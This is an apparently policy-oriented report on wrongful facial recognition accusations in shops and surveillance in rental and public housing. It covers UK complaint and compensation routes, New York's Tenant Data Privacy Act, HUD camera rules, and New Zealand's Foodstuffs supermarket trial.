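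Tesco searches recorded video after a suspected crime. Its trial covered 40 stores, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury’s rolls out Facewatch LFR, Tesco gets retrospective with Auror*. Jucan (2026), in *Unul dintre cele mai mari lanțuri de supermarketuri din lume*, describes the expansion to all 3,000 stores as extending crime-reporting software, while Big Brother Watch describes it as adopting face recognition. Both descriptions are fair, because every store can send incidents to Tesco's central security hub for searching without scanning its customers at the door.

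This arrangement removes several of the dangers of a live alert, because the searcher can take her time and ask a colleague, and no customer is waiting to hear whether he may stay. The ICO still expects the old pictures to be accurate, lawfully obtained and no older than the purpose requires. A wrong result can also do a different kind of damage, such as linking an innocent person to a series of thefts in towns he has never visited, in a file that looks more convincing with each addition.

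Expansion also produces more false matches, because each search covers more pictures. If Tesco searches pictures from 3,000 stores instead of 40, and each store contributes about the same number, a search at the same threshold will return about 75 times as many false matches. Tesco could limit each search to nearby stores, raise the threshold as the collection grows, and require evidence other than the face, such as a car registration or a loyalty card, before it names anyone to the police.

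## Handling complaints and compensating people wrongly accused

Byron Long, 66, bought a £7 packet of cat treats at the B&M discount store in Cardiff Bay on 9 April 2025. When he returned on 29 April, a member of staff told him in front of other customers that he had stolen £75 of goods on the earlier visit and had to leave. Long had stolen nothing. He eventually obtained the shop's recording, which showed him paying for the treats.

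B&M apologised to Long, told him it had removed his data from Facewatch, and offered him a £25 voucher, a third of the value of the goods it had accused him of stealing. He refused the voucher. Shipton (2025), in *Shopper falsely accused following misuse of facial recognition technology*, reported that Long had not been back to the store and was anxious whenever he went shopping.

### Four mistakes

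In Long's case, the cameras recognised the right man, but he had been wrongly listed. The trade publication Biometric Update made the same distinction in *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition*. Facewatch said it had immediately suspended the employee responsible for the entry. By September, Long still did not know why that employee had reported him.

On 27 January 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, approached the wrong man after a facial recognition alert. Three employees told Warren Rajah to leave and took his shopping, but the alert concerned another man who was in the shop at the time. According to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error*, staff answered his questions by pointing to a sign about facial recognition.

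In February 2026, staff at a Home Bargains in Chester told Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old retired health and safety professional, to put everything down and leave. He rang the number on the Facewatch poster and got a recording telling him to send an email, according to SmarterArticles. He learned only through a formal request for his data that someone had wrongly associated him with a shoplifting incident. That sounds like a listing error, although a company might describe a false match in the same words. Clayton told the Guardian that he felt "guilty until proven innocent", Novara Media reported.

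In January 2022 someone committed an armed robbery at a Sunglass Hut in Houston, Texas. A lawsuit by Harvey Murphy Jr., 61, alleges that face recognition software at Macy's mistook him for the robber, and Retail Customer Experience reported that a Macy's representative told police about surveillance footage of him. Murphy could not complain to a shop because he was in jail, where he spent almost two weeks and says he was beaten and sexually assaulted. Prosecutors then verified that he had been outside Texas at the time of the robbery. Rella's *Macy's, Sunglass Hut Sued for $10 Million* describes his claim against Macy's and Luxottica, which owns Sunglass Hut. If the allegations are true, this was a matching error, and by far the most damaging of the four. No outcome appears to have been reported.

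| Person | Mistake | Whom he had to deal with | What he had to supply | Time | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Listing | B&M, Facewatch, then the regulator | Access requests to both companies | No regulator's decision after 19 months | Apology, £25 voucher |
| Rajah | Approach | Facewatch, then Sainsbury's | Copy of his passport, photograph of his face | Facewatch says it replied quickly | Apology, £75 voucher |
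| Clayton | Probably listing | Facewatch, by phone and then in writing | An access request | The law allows a month for a reply | Apology |
| Murphy | Matching, as alleged | Police and prosecutors | Proof that he was in another state | Almost two weeks in jail | None known |

The vouchers were a poor choice even as gestures. Rajah told reporters that he now had "no interest" in shopping at Sainsbury's, and Long had stopped going to B&M.

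### How each company pointed to the other

Sainsbury's sent Rajah to Facewatch. Facewatch took his passport and photograph and told him that it had no incidents or alerts associated with him, which left Sainsbury's to deal with his complaint. Asian Trader's *Debate heats up over facial tech as innocent shopper left humiliated* reported that both companies then blamed human error in the shop. They were right, but Sainsbury's could have told Rajah about the error on the day it happened.

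In Long's case, B&M wrote that its staff "don't always get it right". Facewatch told him that the shop's authorised users "must confirm the accuracy of the information provided". But Facewatch states in its policy that it reviews every incident, as Big Brother Watch pointed out when it complained to the ICO on Long's behalf. Either nobody at Facewatch reviewed B&M's report, or a reviewer could not tell that it was wrong. A reviewer who never saw the till record would be more likely to miss the error.

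Facewatch divides responsibility between itself and its customers, but a wrongly accused shopper can't tell which of them is responsible. He would need to know whether the report, the match or the guard was at fault, and only the companies have the alert. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes a woman who was told to leave a Budgens convenience store by staff who said she had stolen "loads of meat" the week before. She had not been there for months. The software may have confused her with someone else, or an employee may have added the wrong person to the watchlist, and she had no way to know which company to ask.

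The shop that confronted the customer should be the single contact for the complaint. It has the employees, the recordings and the till records, and the customer already knows where it is. It would take the complaint, get what it needs from the vendor and send one answer. With this arrangement, Rajah would not have needed to send anyone his passport, and Clayton could have spoken to a person. In Long's case, B&M had the recording that cleared her in its own building. A single contact would have done little for Murphy once the police had arrested him.

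A shop cannot always answer a complaint alone. Only the shop that wrote a Facewatch report can read it, so a retailer whose alert came from a competitor's report would need a contractual right to get the details from Facewatch. Shops also have an interest in blaming the software.

### Finding out and getting the record corrected

In the UK, anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, and it must normally reply within a month. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition support*, a guide for people in Rajah's position, advises sending separate requests to the shop and the vendor, each with photographs of the person's face and an identity document.

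Facewatch told Asian Trader that it must verify identity by law, and that it deletes the documents immediately. That slightly overstates the law, which allows an organisation to ask for more information when it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. Such doubts are reasonable here, because a reply could reveal an accusation of theft, and without a check somebody could send in a neighbour's photograph to find out whether she is a suspect. But Rajah only needed to know whether staff had stopped the right man, and an employee could have settled that by comparing him with the pictures on her phone again.

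Access requests can also produce incomplete answers. According to the complaint to the ICO, Long's request did not get him the "incident data", which was the accusation itself. Facewatch keeps alerts for only seven days, so the evidence may disappear well before a reply is due. Anyone wrongly stopped should ask both companies that same day to save the alert and the recordings.

Once a person knows what data a company holds about them, they can require it to correct anything inaccurate. The ICO's *How do we consider rights requests for biometric data?* confirms that the rights to correction, erasure and objection all apply to biometric data, with conditions. The person can also ask the company to restrict the data, which means storing it without using it, while it checks a disputed fact. This right is less familiar but may help more, because restricting a watchlist entry would stop the alerts.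 A shop could refuse if it needed the data to protect other people's rights. That argument is much stronger for an entry about a knife than for one about a low-value item such as cat treats. A company that corrects or deletes data must also tell everyone it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

These rights do very little for someone the software mistakes for another person. Home Bargains made a teenager, whom campaigners call Sara, leave its shop after Facewatch's system wrongly matched her to a picture of someone else. She could not demand that Facewatch remove the picture, because it was the other person's data. She could argue that the alert was inaccurate data about her, but deleting it would not prevent another false match.

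Staff also need a way to report bad entries. In November 2026 the ICO formally criticised the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, over a border watchlist system called Helios (ICO, *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, 2026). Before October 2024, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. Under Helios, only the owner of the original data could change a record, and border staff had no dedicated way to report an error. In the first ten days they sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. The Home Office had also told staff to leave personal information out of error reports, which made it almost impossible to tell whose record to fix.

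The Home Office opened a temporary reporting channel in October 2025. By March 2026, staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents through it, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Most of those errors presumably existed before staff had this way to report them.

Facewatch has a similar weak point, because one shop writes a report and others act on it. A guard who realises at the door that an entry is wrong can press "no match", but that is inaccurate because the face did match. Guards need a separate button for disputed entries.

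### Complaining to the shop and to the regulator

Since 19 June 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has required every organisation that decides how to use personal data in the UK to run a complaints process. Under the ICO's *How to deal with data protection complaints* (2026), all such organisations, without exemption, must give people a way to complain, acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, investigate and keep the person informed without undue delay, and then tell them the outcome without undue delay. *Not such a modest duty*, a note by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that this is strictly a duty on organisations and not a new right for individuals.

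The duty to investigate begins when the complaint arrives, not when the 30 days run out, according to the ICO's *What do we do when we receive a complaint?* (2026). People can also complain by phone or face to face. A customer who tells a guard that the system has misidentified him has therefore arguably made a complaint, and the shop should train its guards to pass it on.

The duty is weak on timing, though. It sets no deadline for the answer, whereas Rite Aid would have had 30 days to answer after confirming receipt. An automatic email counts as an acknowledgement, so a shop could acknowledge every complaint before anyone had read it. The British rule also doesn't require a company to answer the phone, so the recording that Clayton heard might still be acceptable as long as someone reads the emails.

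Most people have to complain to the company first, because the regulator, the ICO, will not usually take a case that the company has not seen (LexisNexis, *Data protection complaints*). The ICO gives priority to complaints that involve significant harm, many people, vulnerable individuals or a wider public interest, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Inside the ICO's new enforcement toolkit*. A complaint from a shopper who has already had an apology may not get high priority.

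Long has a stronger case than most because he has continuing mental health problems, Facewatch's system serves thousands of shops, and the ICO told the company in 2023 that it would revisit the matter if anyone reported further incidents. In February, Shipton (2026) reported in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* that the ICO had confirmed to Long that it was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch. The ICO has announced no outcome since.

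A decision would be useful well beyond his case. The complaint claims that the retailer and Facewatch are jointly responsible, a question on which the ICO has withheld its view. It also alleges that the shop's automatic doors hid the sign about face recognition, and raises the question of whether anyone checks an accusation before sharing it. But the ICO can't award Long money, so he would have to settle or go to court to get compensation.

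### What a court can award

UK data protection law lets people claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. When two companies are both responsible for damage from the same use of data, each can be liable to the victim for the whole amount and then recover a share from the other. Long would not have to work out how to split the blame between B&M and Facewatch, which makes a data protection claim the most promising route for someone with a complaint against both a shop and its vendor.

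The main obstacle to suing is cost. In England and Wales, each side in a claim for under £10,000 generally pays its own lawyers, and a solicitor could easily charge more than the court would award. People without a campaign group's support will mostly accept a voucher or give up.

Sara had such support. Biometric Update's *Facewatch, Met Police face lawsuits after facial recognition misidentification* reported that she was taking Facewatch and Home Bargains to court. Facewatch admitted the mistake after she took legal action, according to Big Brother Watch's *Landmark legal challenges launched against facial recognition after police and retailer misidentifications*. No judgment or settlement has been reported since then, in May 2024.

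A person whom a guard has publicly called a thief can sue for defamation without proving that the accusation cost them money, but they must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if only strangers heard. They have only a year to sue. The company can argue that it gave a warning in good faith to people with a proper interest in it, such as staff at other shops. That defence fails if the company acted maliciously. A former guard at a shop using Facewatch has alleged that shops listed innocent people for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026).

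A company can save money by apologising early. *Morris v Local World* (Bridgman Baker, 2016), a commentary on a misidentification case involving twins, describes the "offer of amends", a formal offer to correct the statement, apologise and pay. It can reduce damages by up to 50%, and a claimant who rejects it will lose unless he can show malice. A settlement can also include a statement read in open court, which makes the correction as public as the accusation.

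A discrimination claim would suit someone from a group that the software misidentifies more often than others. The Equality Act 2010 bars shops from treating customers worse because of race or sex, and from practices that put such a group at a disadvantage without good reason. A single mistake proves little about how often the system errs, so the claimant would need its false alert rates at the threshold the shop uses. Only the shop and vendor could produce those figures, if anyone has measured them.

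The known compensation figures for misidentification come from claims against the police. In 2024 Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom officers had wrongly arrested over watches stolen from a shop after a face search matched his driving licence photograph to a still from the shop's camera. South Wales Police also settled a claim by a man they had arrested after a face recognition operator picked him out as a possible match. According to One Pump Court's *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim*, he had been in custody for about 13 hours when his solicitor asked to see the picture of the suspect and saw at once that it showed someone else.

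No shop appears to have paid a publicly known sum of money for an accusation that began with a face match. Illinois law sets fixed damages for scanning people without a release, but the amount doesn't change if staff also accuse the person of theft. In Britain, as far as is publicly known, shops typically offer a voucher for £25 to £75.

### A procedure with deadlines

A retailer can do much better than the legal minimum at little cost, because the average Facewatch shop gets too few alerts for disputes to be frequent. The proposed deadlines below all fall well within the 30 days the law allows just to acknowledge a complaint.

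| When | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| Before the customer leaves | Compares the pictures again with a second employee, returns any shopping, and gives the customer a reference number and a named manager's phone number |
| The same day | Saves the alert, the recordings and the till records, and has the vendor suspend the entry or picture in every shop |
| Within 3 working days | Has someone who neither wrote the report nor approached the customer decide which kind of mistake it was |
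| Within 7 days | Explains in writing what happened, and confirms removal from every shared list and from any file sent to the police |
| Within 14 days | Pays compensation |
| Every three months | Publishes the number of disputed alerts and their causes |

At the door, staff should tell the customer the date and nature of the alleged offence. The woman at Budgens could at least answer the claim about the meat. In Long's case, a date would have led a manager straight to the recording. An alert that reads only "theft" doesn't give staff the date, so the vendor would have to add it. Staff should not show the customer the watchlist picture unless they are sure it is of him, because they could be revealing an accusation against someone else.

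Suspending an entry whenever a customer disputes it would sometimes help a thief, but only for three days. Staff would have just seen his face and could still ask him to leave if he misbehaved. If an entry includes a warning of violence, the shop could keep the alert active during the check and have staff only watch the person from a distance.

The right correction depends on the kind of mistake. After a listing error, deleting one entry may not be enough, and the shop should also re-examine the same employee's other entries. Facewatch suspended the B&M user, but someone who misread one recording, or who listed people out of spite, may have done it more than once. When the cause of a mistake is unclear, the safest course is to switch the alerts off until it is known. According to SmarterArticles, a Sainsbury's in East Dulwich, south London, suspended its use of Facewatch after staff misidentified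 a customer, Matt Arnold, in August 2026.

The shop should pay compensation in money, then recover it from the vendor if the vendor was at fault. The 2025 guidelines for British discrimination cases set a range of £1,200 to £12,100 for the least serious injuries to feelings. A brief, polite mistake deserves less than that, perhaps an apology and £100. A search, a public accusation or a watchlist entry shared with other shops is closer to the cases those guidelines cover. Regular payments might attract invented complaints, but the shop could check the alert log and the recording to see whether staff had stopped the person.

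Publishing counts of wrongful flags by cause would also reduce guesswork about how many people are affected. Big Brother Watch said 21 wrongly flagged people had been in contact with it in the year to May 2026. Facewatch could work out a better number from its own records, starting with how many access requests ended with it deleting an entry.

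## How the duties change for landlords

A shopper who dislikes a shop's cameras can usually go to another shop, but a tenant who dislikes the camera at her front door would have to move. If the law limits her rent, she may never find another flat at the same price. She passes the camera every day for years, so its records can show when she works, who visits and who stays the night. Her children and guests, who never signed a lease, pass it too. Her landlord can use those records to evict her.

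In other ways, landlords are better placed than shops to treat people properly, because they know who their tenants are. They can ask each tenant for consent and give a key to anyone who refuses. A landlord in Brooklyn proposed a face recognition system without first asking any of the tenants.

### Atlantic Plaza Towers

In July 2018 Robert Nelson, whose company owns the two Atlantic Plaza Towers blocks in Brownsville, applied to New York State for permission to install a face recognition entry system called StoneLock. He did not tell the tenants, according to Legal Services NYC's *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord's Application* (2019), a statement by the tenants' lawyers. They found out that autumn in a letter from Homes and Community Renewal, the state agency that oversees rent-stabilised housing, where the law limits rent increases. Nelson needed the agency's approval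 because a new entry system changes the services that come with a tenancy. The development has 718 flats, and the agency had never handled a face recognition application, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Brownsville tenants say facial recognition tech is a ploy for gentrification* (2019).

Hundreds of tenants wrote to object. In February 2019 Nelson's company sent a security representative to explain the system, but tenants said he could not tell them who would have access to their data, how accurate the software was or why the buildings needed it. On 1 May more than 130 of them filed a legal objection.

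The tenants argued that the buildings already had a guard, cameras running day and night, and key fobs, and that their landlord, Nelson, had not identified any security problem these failed to solve. The agency had allowed key fob systems in other buildings only if their databases held no confidential personal information, and the tenants considered a face template at least as sensitive as that information. They also had a legal right to renew their leases on the same terms, and handing over biometric data would be a new term. About 90% of the tenants were people of colour and 80% were women. Researchers had found face recognition less accurate for both groups, so the system might lock tenants out of their homes.

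The last argument got much of the attention, but it was the least certain because nobody had tested StoneLock on these tenants. The first argument is stronger. Australian regulators asked shops essentially the same question about less intrusive measures, and Nelson already had those measures in place. Tenants also had grounds to doubt that the system was only for security. They said that the building manager pushed photographs under their doors and accused them of breaking rules, in some cases by talking to neighbours about why they opposed the plan.

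In November 2019 Nelson told a tenants' meeting that he was dropping the plan, according to Gothamist's *Brooklyn landlord does about face facial recognition plan*. He withdrew the application the next day, so the state agency never ruled on whether a landlord may require tenants to scan their faces.

The tenants won largely because Nelson had to ask permission, which gave them notice, several months to organise and an official body to write to. In a building without rent regulation, they might not have learned of the system until the installers arrived. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) reports that the owners of two other lower-income complexes in New York also backed down after tenants resisted. Most known systems are in expensive buildings that advertise them as a convenience. Guerrero found 182 flats rented since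 2021 whose listings on one property website mentioned face recognition entry, but landlords do not have to register their systems, so nobody knows how many there are.

### New York City's Tenant Data Privacy Act

In April 2021 the New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 63* (2021), known as the Tenant Data Privacy Act. It covers apartment buildings with electronic entry systems, including those that use fobs, phone apps or facial recognition. Owners who already had such a system had until January 2023 to comply.

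| Step | What the Act requires of the landlord |
|---|---|
| Getting consent | Express consent from each tenant or guest, in writing or through an app, and written permission from a parent for a child |
| Collecting data | Only the minimum needed to run the entry system |
| Telling tenants | A plain-language policy covering what the system collects, who receives it, how long the landlord keeps it and what happens after a breach |
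| Providing another way in | No tenant has to use the system to enter her own flat |
| Keeping entry records | Destroy or anonymise them within 90 days |
| Keeping face data | Remove it within 90 days after a tenant moves out or withdraws consent |
| Using the data | Only to open and monitor doors, never to harass or evict a tenant |
| Sharing the data | No sale, and disclosure only in listed cases, such as to the system's operator with the tenant's authorisation |
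| Answering in court | Tenants can sue over an unlawful sale, for $200 to $1,000 each per sale, or for their losses and possibly punitive damages |

A tenant who refuses a face scan can insist on an ordinary key to her flat, but the Act does not say how she gets through the building's front door. A court might well decide that a key is useless to a tenant who can't reach her flat. The Act also does not say whether a landlord can refuse to rent to a new applicant who won't consent to face scans.

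Most of these rules do not cover cameras that monitor an entrance but do not open the door. The Act defines an entry system as one that grants entry, and it specifically excludes video from cameras that only monitor entrances. A landlord could apparently use face matching on lobby cameras to compare every visitor with a watchlist, and use the recordings in an eviction case, without breaking the Act. The city's rule requiring signs would not apply either, since it covers shops, restaurants and entertainment venues.

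The right to sue under the Act is narrower still. It does not cover a landlord who scans a tenant without consent, keeps her entry records for years or uses them to evict her. She could presumably raise the ban on using the records this way as a defence in an eviction case, and she keeps any claims under other laws. The city's housing department only has to tell tenants and owners about the Act. No court judgment or penalty under it appears to have been reported. An Illinois tenant, by contrast, can sue a private landlord just for failing to get a signed release.

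A landlord may also give entry data to the authorities for an "active law enforcement investigation" without a court order. Tenants' groups fear that immigration officers will use this. Guerrero describes Associated Press reports that officers subpoenaed landlords for information about tenants, and a housing lawyer's account of landlords threatening to report tenants as a way to evict them or raise their rent. Neither account involves face data. The surest protection is for the landlord not to hold the data, which is one reason campaigners want a ban.

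### Proposals to ban face recognition in homes

Members of the New York City Council have introduced a bill three times to ban owners of apartment buildings from using any biometric technology that identifies tenants or their guests. The ban would cover the lobby cameras that the 2021 Act leaves out. The first bill lapsed with 21 sponsors, according to the bill tracker intro.nyc (*NYC Council Introduction 1024*, 2023). The second lapsed without a vote, although its 27 sponsors were a majority of the 51 members (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 425*, 2024).

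Pierina Sanchez introduced the current version in January 2026. The council held a hearing on 2 March, and the bill then stayed in committee. A separate bill by Shahana Hanif would ban face recognition in shops, arenas and other businesses open to the public. By August it had 28 sponsors and the support of the mayor's administration, according to Lane (2026), in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*. The council's speaker had not endorsed it. Lane also mentions a companion bill by Sanchez, apparently the housing bill, that had neither a majority nor the support of the city's consumer commissioner. The 2024 housing bill died despite majority support, so the number of sponsors is not a good guide to whether either bill will pass.

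Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* lists four active state bills that together would ban landlords, businesses, schools and the police from using facial recognition. A state ban on its use in homes was already under discussion when Nelson gave up his plan in 2019.

A complete ban would also stop tenants who want face recognition from having it, including some who have trouble using keys. Campaigners could reply that a tenant's agreement means little when the landlord controls her home. A less drastic change would let tenants sue over any breach of the 2021 Act and extend the Act to cameras that only watch the door. But landlords would still hold face data, which hackers or immigration officers might get.

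### Cameras in public housing

About 3,300 local agencies run public housing in the United States with money from the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Some of them have bought cameras with HUD grants meant for fighting crime. *Eyes on the poor* (MacMillan, 2023), a Washington Post investigation based partly on contact with more than 60 agencies, found that some agencies also used those cameras to enforce minor rules.

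To help evict two tenants, the housing authority in Steubenville, Ohio, showed a judge footage of one spitting in a hallway and the other taking a cart from a shared laundry room. It threatened to evict a third, Melanie Otis, for lending her key fob to a friend who was bringing her groceries. Otis has poor eyesight, and the authority let her stay after she explained. Its director said that other factors had contributed to its concerns about all three.

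In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the housing authority suspected that Tania Acabou's former husband was living with her and not paying rent. Its rules allowed overnight visitors for 21 nights a year. Staff placed a digital marker beside her front door in the camera software, which then retrieved all footage of movement there. A manager later pointed a portable camera at the back door. Acabou said that her former husband lived elsewhere and came to look after their two children while she worked and studied. She agreed to leave to avoid an eviction on her record, and moved to a smaller, more expensive flat.

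A ban on using any camera to police overnight guests would have protected Acabou, but a ban on face recognition would not have, because her landlord built this case with software that searched for movement.

There are no national figures on evictions based on camera footage. Public housing evictions roughly doubled in 2022 in the places one research group tracks, but a pandemic ban on evictions had recently ended, so the cameras' share of the increase is unknown. Evidence on the benefits is also thin. Officials in Richmond, Virginia, credited new cameras with helping to solve 10 of 14 homicides in a year, but *Surveillance Technology in Public Housing Over-surveils but Under-protects* (Carr, 2024) cites research by the Urban Institute, a think tank, that found no statistical effect on crime. Both can be true, because cameras may help to solve crimes without deterring them.

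Of 41 agencies that told the Post they had bought cameras with HUD grants, 11 had face recognition and six planned to use it. One of the six, in Cincinnati, intended to search for lease violations, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive. Scott County, Virginia, installed about one camera for every two residents and loaded pictures of everyone it had barred from its property into the system. By May 2023 the system had produced one match, a man barred over a domestic violence incident that had not led to criminal charges. The match was correct, but a single match is almost no evidence of the system's precision. In a test by the research company IPVM, about 15% of matches from the same maker's cameras were wrong, rising to as many as 85% when people wore masks or stood at an angle. The maker said IPVM had not used the most precise setting.

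In April 2023, after the Post showed HUD its evidence, the department barred future grant recipients from spending the money on "automated surveillance and facial recognition technology". It did not define those terms, and agencies could keep using cameras they already had. The grants total only about $10 million a year. New Bedford paid for its cameras from its ordinary budget, so the ban would not have applied to it.

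A letter to agencies that September was more relevant to tenants like Acabou. Monocchio (2023), a senior HUD official, wrote that agencies should use surveillance only to identify threats to residents' safety, and should end tenancies only for serious violence or multiple serious breaches of the lease. That would rule out evicting someone for taking a laundry cart. But the letter set no penalty, and earlier that year HUD had said that using grant-funded cameras against lease violations did not break the grant's terms. Charlottesville, Virginia, went further. After talking to residents, it pledged not to use its new cameras to enforce leases at all.

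For *Rental Housing* (2025), GAO, Congress's audit office, interviewed ten public housing agencies, and all ten wanted clearer direction from HUD on face recognition. Six did not know what counted as adequate consent, and asked whether a sign was enough and what to do if a tenant refused. Five wanted to know how to manage the data, for example how long to keep a picture after someone moved out. HUD first told GAO that it had no plans to issue more guidance because it wanted to preserve agencies' autonomy. By December 2025, according to GAO, it had promised written guidance on all these points but given no date. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would instead prohibit biometric surveillance in public and federally assisted housing.

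### Shopping centres and private streets

Landlords of places open to the public can rarely get consent, so their position is closer to a shop's. Cadillac Fairview, one of Canada's largest owners of shopping centres, put small cameras inside the electronic maps at 12 of its malls and used software to estimate shoppers' ages and sexes. In October 2020 the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia found that it had done this without valid consent. The company had relied on stickers on the entrance doors that referred people to its privacy policy.

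Cadillac Fairview said it did not identify anyone and kept pictures only briefly. The commissioners found about five million numerical representations of faces in a database held by its vendor. The company had not known about the database, and the vendor could not explain why it had kept the data, because the programmer responsible had left. Cadillac Fairview had switched the cameras off in 2018, and it deleted the data it had no legal reason to keep. It refused to promise that it would get express consent if it used similar technology again, and the federal commissioner had no power to fine it. No guard had stopped anyone because of this system, so the only harm was to privacy. But a landlord that does not know what its vendor stores can't give tenants or shoppers accurate notice.

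The private owners of King's Cross, a 67-acre estate of offices, shops, homes and public squares in London, ran live face matching on one of its busiest streets. After the Financial Times revealed this in August 2019, the owners said that two cameras had used it between 2016 and 2018 to help the police prevent and detect crime. The Metropolitan Police first denied any involvement, then admitted supplying pictures of seven people. The cameras therefore scanned everyone who walked past to look for a few suspects, and the public learned of this more than a year after it had ended.

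The ICO investigated the estate but does not appear to have published a decision. In 2021 the Information Commissioner said that none of the organisations in her office's completed investigations of live face recognition had been able to fully justify using it. All had stopped or decided not to start.

The owner of Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, used a face recognition watchlist to keep out lawyers from firms that were suing it, a purpose unrelated to safety. At another of its venues, staff turned away a mother accompanying a group of Girl Scouts because she worked for one of those firms. The software had identified her correctly and she met the owner's criteria for the list, so more accurate matching would not have helped her. In June 2026 hackers broke into the company's systems and, when it did not pay a ransom, published data that included face recognition records and surveillance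 logs from up to 26 million visitors.

### Going through the operator's steps in housing

A landlord can fit an ordinary lock instead of face recognition at a front door, so convenience is a reason to offer face entry to people who want it, but not to impose it on everyone. Any impact assessment should cover the tenants' children and guests, and state whether the landlord will ever use the records in a dispute. A lobby camera that compares everyone with a list of barred people needs a stronger justification, much as it would in a shop.

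The landlord should ask residents for consent on a form separate from the lease, because a sign is not enough for people who live there. Anyone who declines should get a key or fob that opens the same doors at the same hours, at no extra cost. That would answer the public housing agencies' question about tenants who refuse. Tenants can let guests in over an intercom, which avoids enrolling the guests.

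Testing also changes, because the usual error at a door is a failure to recognise someone who should get in. Suppose 1,500 people live in a complex the size of Atlantic Plaza Towers and each comes home twice a day. If the software fails on 1% of attempts, it will wrongly refuse entry 30 times a day, or about seven times a year for each resident. But failures are not spread evenly, and a resident whom the system fails to recognise 10% of the time will be shut out about every five days. Such residents are more likely to be people whose age, sex or skin tone the software handles poorly. The landlord should therefore check the failure rate for each resident as well as the average.

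A shop can protect innocent people by raising the match threshold, but at a front door a higher threshold shuts out more residents. If each resident also carries a fob, the landlord can set the threshold lower, because a stranger would need to steal a fob and resemble its owner. Without a fob, the software compares each person with all 1,500 residents. Even if it confuses only one pair of strangers in 10,000, an outsider has about a 14% chance of matching a resident and getting in. Face recognition without a fob may therefore be less secure than the system it replaces.

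The dangerous listing error at a front door is failing to remove someone who should no longer be let in, such as a former partner whom a court has ordered to stay away. New York's 90-day limit, which is meant to protect tenants' data, is much too long for this, so landlords should cancel access the same day. A landlord who also keeps a list of barred people should give each person on it a written reason and a way to appeal, since the list may include a tenant's relatives.

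If a facial recognition door system fails to recognise a resident, she needs another way in immediately, even at night or during a power cut. A phone line open only in office hours is not enough. The landlord should then find out whether a new photo or a different camera position would fix the problem, and switch her to a fob if not. The landlord should also pay for any locksmith or hotel she needed.

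Mistakes in using recordings against tenants take longer to show and can do much more harm. A legal aid lawyer in New Bedford told the Post that tenants without lawyers often made bad decisions because officials cited footage they never produced. A landlord who relies on a recording should give the tenant a copy and enough time to get advice and explain what it shows before asking her to leave. In Otis's case, the explanation was that a friend had brought the shopping.

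## Which duties reduced harm

Regulators have issued fines, orders and advice to users of face matching for years, but hardly any measured what happened to customers afterwards. The best evidence comes from New Zealand, where the Privacy Commissioner followed a 2024 trial in 25 supermarkets while an outside firm counted alerts, mistakes and violent incidents.

A duty can help customers by reducing how many faces a shop scans, how many alerts are wrong, or how many innocent people staff confront. Reducing one of these does not necessarily reduce the others. A second employee who checks each alert can prevent wrong accusations, but the cameras still scan everyone. Bunnings deleted unmatched faces quickly, but this did not prevent any scans or wrong accusations.

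### The New Zealand supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island is a co-operative of about 320 owner-run supermarkets and other grocery stores. *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* (O'Shea, 2024, Consumer NZ) reports that its stores had used face matching since at least 2018 and that 29 had it by November 2022. The regulator asked whether the company had recorded any effect on safety, and apparently it had not. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended a proper trial and opened a formal inquiry to run alongside it, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*.

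The trial ran from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Scarlatti, an analytics firm paid by Foodstuffs, designed and evaluated it. The plan was to compare the 25 stores with control stores that did not use the system. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Terms of Reference* for the inquiry listed data from Auror and estimates of customer numbers as the information to compare.

The comparison with control stores partly broke down. Sagen's guest post for a civil liberties group, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, cites the inquiry report's account that the control stores lost enthusiasm and stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluator relied more on how outcomes changed over time. The stores were also not randomly assigned.

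It is hard to tell which way this skewed the result. If control stores left incidents out of the log, they would look safer than they were and the cameras would look less useful. But if Foodstuffs put cameras in stores that had just had a bad few months, incidents there would probably have fallen anyway. Sagen's conclusion that the trial failed to show the technology was necessary seems too strong, but the result deserves less confidence than one from a randomised trial.

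### How much violence it prevented

Scarlatti's best estimate was that face matching cut serious harmful behaviour by 16%. In its December 2024 statement, *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*, Foodstuffs North Island put this reduction at around 100 events. The company had announced 130 in September, and its later documents give 115. In the December statement, it called the evidence "strong" but gave no range around the estimate.

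If a 16% cut prevented 100 events, about 625 would otherwise have happened. The average store avoided four events in seven months. Ordinary swings in the company's figures were much larger. It reported a 42% fall in serious incidents in a single quarter, apparently across all its stores, more than nine in ten of which had no cameras in the trial.

The events were also milder than the word "serious" suggests, since they included verbal abuse and disorderly conduct. Foodstuffs counted 40 assaults across the company between July and September 2024. Even if the trial stores had several times their share of assaults, most of the 100 prevented events cannot have been assaults.

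O'Shea noticed that all 320 stores together had reported 130 incidents of assault or abuse in the six months to March 2024, the same number that Foodstuffs first said it had avoided in 25 stores. Disorderly conduct might account for much of the gap, because the earlier count doesn't seem to include it. Foodstuffs refused to give Consumer NZ its figures for the trial stores, so the magazine could not check.

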